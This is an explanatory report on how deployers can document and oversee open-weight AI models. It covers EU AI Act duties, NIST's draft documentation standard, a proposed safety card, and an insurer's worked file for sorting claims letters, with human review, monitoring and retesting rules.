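The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

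The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reports more than thirty recipients and says some of the requests concern copyright and transparency, especially those sent to companies that had not published a training summary.

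Companies that build on a model can also complain about missing documents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the complainant must identify itself, show that it builds a system on the model, and give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. An insurer could attach to its complaint the request that the developer did not answer. It should first check the model's release date, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, including DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

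The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the main changes, none of which affects Article 53. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* notes that negotiators kept the timetable for the article's transparency and copyright duties. The largest change postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education to December 2027.

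Two California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 require developers to publish information that deployers anywhere can read. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It covers companies with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and Chae and colleagues point out that most open-weight models fall below that level. AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets, including when they collected the data.

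### Two proposed formats

In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft standard, AI 300-1, for public documents about models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides a basic template and a more detailed default version. The standard would be voluntary. NIST plans to submit the final version to the INCITS/AI committee, which represents the United States in international work on AI standards. It would become a project of the international bodies ISO and IEC only if that committee proposed it and their joint AI subcommittee accepted it.

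The basic model template has eight main fields. Only the one that identifies the model is compulsory, so a document that only named the model would conform. The default version is stricter. It recommends, for example, that developers describe the training datasets and evaluation methods, but a document can omit recommended fields and still conform.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models that puts heritage first. For each earlier model used to build the new one, the developer states whether it supplied weights, training examples, answers to imitate or feedback, and which behaviours it influenced. The developer then goes through post-training stage by stage and records whether people or another model supplied the feedback. Another section covers how the model behaves in tests, such as how it responds to a harmful request that a user makes directly, rewords, or builds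 up to over several messages.

The table compares both formats with what EU law provides, using the fields a deployer needs.

| Field | EU law (Annex XII and the public summary) | NIST default version | Safety card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and file hashes | Release date and software versions | Version recommended, cryptographic signature optional | Name and version, no hash |
| Heritage | Models that wrote synthetic data | One optional field | Detailed, strongly recommended |
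| Data coverage and dates | Main sources, newest data, selection methods | Recommended, through a separate dataset document | Mostly tick-boxes on whether documents exist |
| Post-training | Little beyond the data | Optional | Detailed, strongly recommended |
| Serving configuration | Software, input limits, integration instructions | Mostly out of scope | Tool access only |
| Evaluations | Test data but no required results | Methods and results recommended, uncertainty optional | Test size, judge and date; benchmark scores optional |
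| Known failures | Only through the general duty to explain limitations | Recommended if not obvious to users | Strongly recommended |
| Untested conditions | None | No separate field | Strongly recommended |
| Change log | Documents must stay up to date | Optional | Dates of last update and next review |
| Contact | Developer's name and contact details, in the public summary | Recommended for models available to outsiders | Contact for safety concerns |

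The safety card is the only format from which a deployer would learn much about untested conditions. It has a box for untested languages, and a council that receives emails in Welsh would learn more from a tick in that box than from a page of scores from tests in English.

Chae and colleagues want to replace vague warnings with disclosures that others can check, but many of the card's items are tick-boxes, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which a developer could tick after ten attempts or ten thousand. The card has spaces for the size of the jailbreak test and its success rate, and a deployer should give little weight to a tick if those are blank.

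NIST's format is better for data. Its dataset template has fields for sources, cleaning, synthetic text and the period the data describes, which would help an insurer work out whether a model had learned last year's flood rules. But it has no field for languages, and a model developer can skip requirements if it doesn't have the information or can't reveal it.

### Whole systems and the burden of paperwork

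NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026. For deployers, the most important issue is the draft's scope. The project's title for the topic refers to "system and data characteristics", but the draft defines a model as only its architecture and weights. This definition excludes filters on the model's output and most of the serving software.

Amironesei and Dunietz found no principled way to include some of the parts around a model and leave out others, and they consider documentation practices for whole systems too immature to standardise. They asked reviewers how the draft could cover more parts without covering entire systems. One reasonable answer would be to include whatever the developer ships in the same release, such as the chat template and recommended settings. The developer already knows what it uploaded, and the faults that broke Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM involved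 those files.

NIST reports strong indications from companies that a common format would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read model documentation. Fuller documentation still creates work, which is the usual objection to it. According to NIST's draft, extra steps can delay a release, a long document is harder to keep current, and too much detail can overwhelm readers. NIST therefore makes most fields optional, which keeps the burden low but lets developers skip the fields that deployers most need.

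A broader version of the objection draws on research showing that consumer disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model documents are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, and that weak voluntary documents may lead governments to impose heavier rules.

That reply works for a bank with its own engineers, but less well for a small council whose IT officer has one afternoon to choose a model. Documents for such readers should list the known failures and untested conditions on the first page and put training details later.

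### The deployer's file

Neither format was designed to hold everything a deployer needs, because much of that information doesn't come from the developer. The deployer should keep its own file for each system it runs, with the ten fields below, and record where each entry came from. It should also record which fields are empty, since they determine what to test or restrict.

| Field | Decision it informs | Who can supply it | What can stand in when it is missing |
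|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and file hashes | Whether old test results still apply | The deployer for its own copy, the host for a hosted one | A fixed set of inputs, rerun regularly |
| Heritage | Whether another model's faults may appear here, and which model could check this one's work | The developer; outsiders who compare weights can supply part | Checks by people or fixed rules instead of a second model |
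| Data coverage and dates | Which languages, documents and rules to test first | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | Tests on the deployer's own documents, with current rules in the prompt |
| Post-training | Which refusals, opinions and habits to look for | The developer | Tests that change one feature at a time |
| Serving configuration | How to run the model as the developer intended | The developer for recommended settings, the host or deployer for actual ones | Reproducing a published score |
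| Evaluations and their conditions | Whether the model deserves a trial | Developers, governments and researchers | The deployer's own test |
| Known failures | Which inputs a person should handle | The developer, researchers and other deployers | A search of public fault reports, then a small trial with staff watching |
| Untested conditions | What to test or exclude before launch | Whoever ran each evaluation | Treating every condition the evaluator doesn't mention as untested |
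| Change log | When to retest | The developer, the host and the deployer, each for its own changes | Fixed files, with no automatic updates |
| Contact | Where to report a fault, and who can stop the system | The developer, the host and the deployer | The release's public discussion page and a named member of staff |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the code will almost certainly change. The deployer can calculate hashes in minutes, and should do so for the tokenizer, the chat template and the settings files as well as the weights. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not whether the files are any good.

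A host's customer can't calculate these hashes because it doesn't have the files. It has to rely on what the host declares and on repeated tests, such as the checks Moonshot publishes for hosts of its Kimi models.

Some substitutes are much weaker than the facts they replace. Tests can show how well a model reads Polish letters, but they can't rule out that it memorised private letters during training. The deployer could reduce that risk by using the model only to sort letters into fixed categories and never to write to customers. Information about a model's heritage is also hard to replace, because comparing weights doesn't detect distillation.

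The change log may be the easiest field to fill in correctly for a downloaded model, since the model stays the same until the insurer changes it. But someone has to check the release page for corrections.

### A completed file for claims letters

Suppose the insurer receives 192,000 letters a year in English, 6,000 in Polish and 2,000 in Welsh. It downloads a 14-billion-parameter model released under a permissive open-source licence. Training took less than $10^{25}$ operations, so the developer must publish a training summary but does not have to supply the Annex XII information. The insurer fills in its file as follows.

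| Field | Entry | What the insurer does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and file hashes | 8-bit weights from the March 2026 release; hashes saved for every file | Software checks the hashes at each start and stops if one differs |
| Heritage | Parent model named in the card; the training summary names another company's model as a source of synthetic data | Follows fault reports on both, and doesn't use either to check this model |
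| Data coverage and dates | Mostly web text, newest from October 2025; amounts of Polish and Welsh unknown | Tests each language separately and puts current claims rules in the prompt |
| Post-training | Methods named, no examples published | Tests changes of language, region and customer's name |
| Serving configuration | Engine version, template, sampling settings and a limit of 16,000 tokens recorded | Sends longer letters to staff instead of cutting them short |
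| Evaluations and their conditions | Developer: English benchmarks at 16 bits. Insurer: 1,000 English, 300 Polish and 60 Welsh letters at 8 bits | Relies on its own results for filing |
| Known failures | Files 5% of English letters with refusal wording as already refused | Has a person confirm every refusal |
| Untested conditions | Handwriting, letters in two languages, business premises, any host's copy | Sends such letters to staff, and tests a host before using it |
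| Change log | Dates and reasons for each change to the prompt or software; nothing from the developer | Checks the release page every month |
| Contact | Developer's contact details from the training summary; the claims manager in-house | Lets the claims manager switch the model off without asking IT |

The 5% figure comes from the 500 English test letters with refusal wording. The model misfiled none of the other 500 English letters as refused, and none of the Polish or Welsh letters. But by the $3/n$ rule, the Polish failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 letters a year. The Welsh rate could be as high as 5%, or 100 letters a year, even though the insurer receives only a third as many letters in Welsh as in Polish.

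The insurer has staff read every Welsh letter, about eight per working day, and record the correct filing for each one. After 30 working days they will have another 240 labelled letters, which brings the Welsh test up to 300. If the model does well enough on that larger test, staff could stop reading every Welsh letter.

### Limits on use

The most important limit is that a person must read the letter before anyone acts on the model's suggestion that a claim has already been refused. If the model files 4% of letters this way, staff will have about 32 to read each working day. At two minutes each, that takes just over an hour.

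The insurer can use this rule without knowing why the model fails, so it covers untested causes of wrong refusals as well as quoted refusals, which the insurer has tested. The rule is also cheaper than running the thousands of extra tests needed to show that the model almost never misfiles ordinary letters. Under the rule, someone would have read the burst-pipe letter before the insurer told the woman that it had already refused her claim.

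The rule's weakness is that people who see mostly correct filings may start approving them without reading. To test for this, the insurer can add ten letters with known misfilings to the pile each week and count how many the staff catch. If they catch only six, they are missing about 40% of such errors and the check needs changing, perhaps by hiding the model's proposal until the reader has decided.

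The insurer also prohibits using the model to decide whether to pay a claim, judge whether a customer is honest or write letters. Other departments may want to use it for these tasks because it is already installed, but none of the tests in the file covers these uses.

### Monitoring

Some monitoring needs no human labels. The insurer can watch the share of letters that the model files as refused, which is normally 4%. A share works better than a count because the number of letters triples after a storm. An alarm that goes off above 6% would catch a serious serving fault on the day it appeared, and at 800 letters a day, chance alone would trigger it less than once a year.

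A fault in one language may not be noticeable in the daily total. The insurer receives only about 24 Polish letters a day, so if the number the model filed as refused doubled, the total would rise by about one. The insurer should also keep monthly figures for each language. In a month with 500 Polish letters, a rise from 20 filed as refused to 40 would be easy to notice.

The alarm also can't detect letters that go to the wrong team. To catch these, staff refile 60 randomly chosen letters each week without seeing the model's answer. If a software fault started sending 5% of letters to the wrong team, the first week's sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The insurer would then compare the number of misfiled letters with earlier weeks, since the model also made some mistakes before the fault.

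### Events that require retesting

The file should state in advance what triggers a new test, because a team with a deadline can easily persuade itself that a change is minor.

| Event | What the insurer reruns |
|---|---|
| New weights, different precision or fine-tuning | Every test in the file |
| New engine version, template or host | The comparison of tokens, one published benchmark and 300 saved letters |
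| New prompt or tool | The saved letters, including quoted refusals and hidden instructions |
| New insurance product, language or letter format | A new set of letters of that kind, labelled by staff |
| A published fault in this model or one it learned from | A test that adds the faulty feature to ordinary letters |
| An alarm from monitoring | The saved requests behind the suspicious filings, several times each |

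During storms, the insurer sends its overflow to a host, so it should test the host's copy of the model in a quiet month. It should then repeat a short version of the test, perhaps 60 letters run five times each, before it sends any real overflow. If the host's copy fails, the least urgent letters can wait for the insurer's own machine.

The insurer should also keep old versions of the file, together with the weights and software they describe, for as long as a customer can dispute a claim. If the woman with the burst pipe complains 18 months later, the insurer can load the same weights, send the saved request and see what the model does. With a closed model, the version the insurer used may no longer be available.
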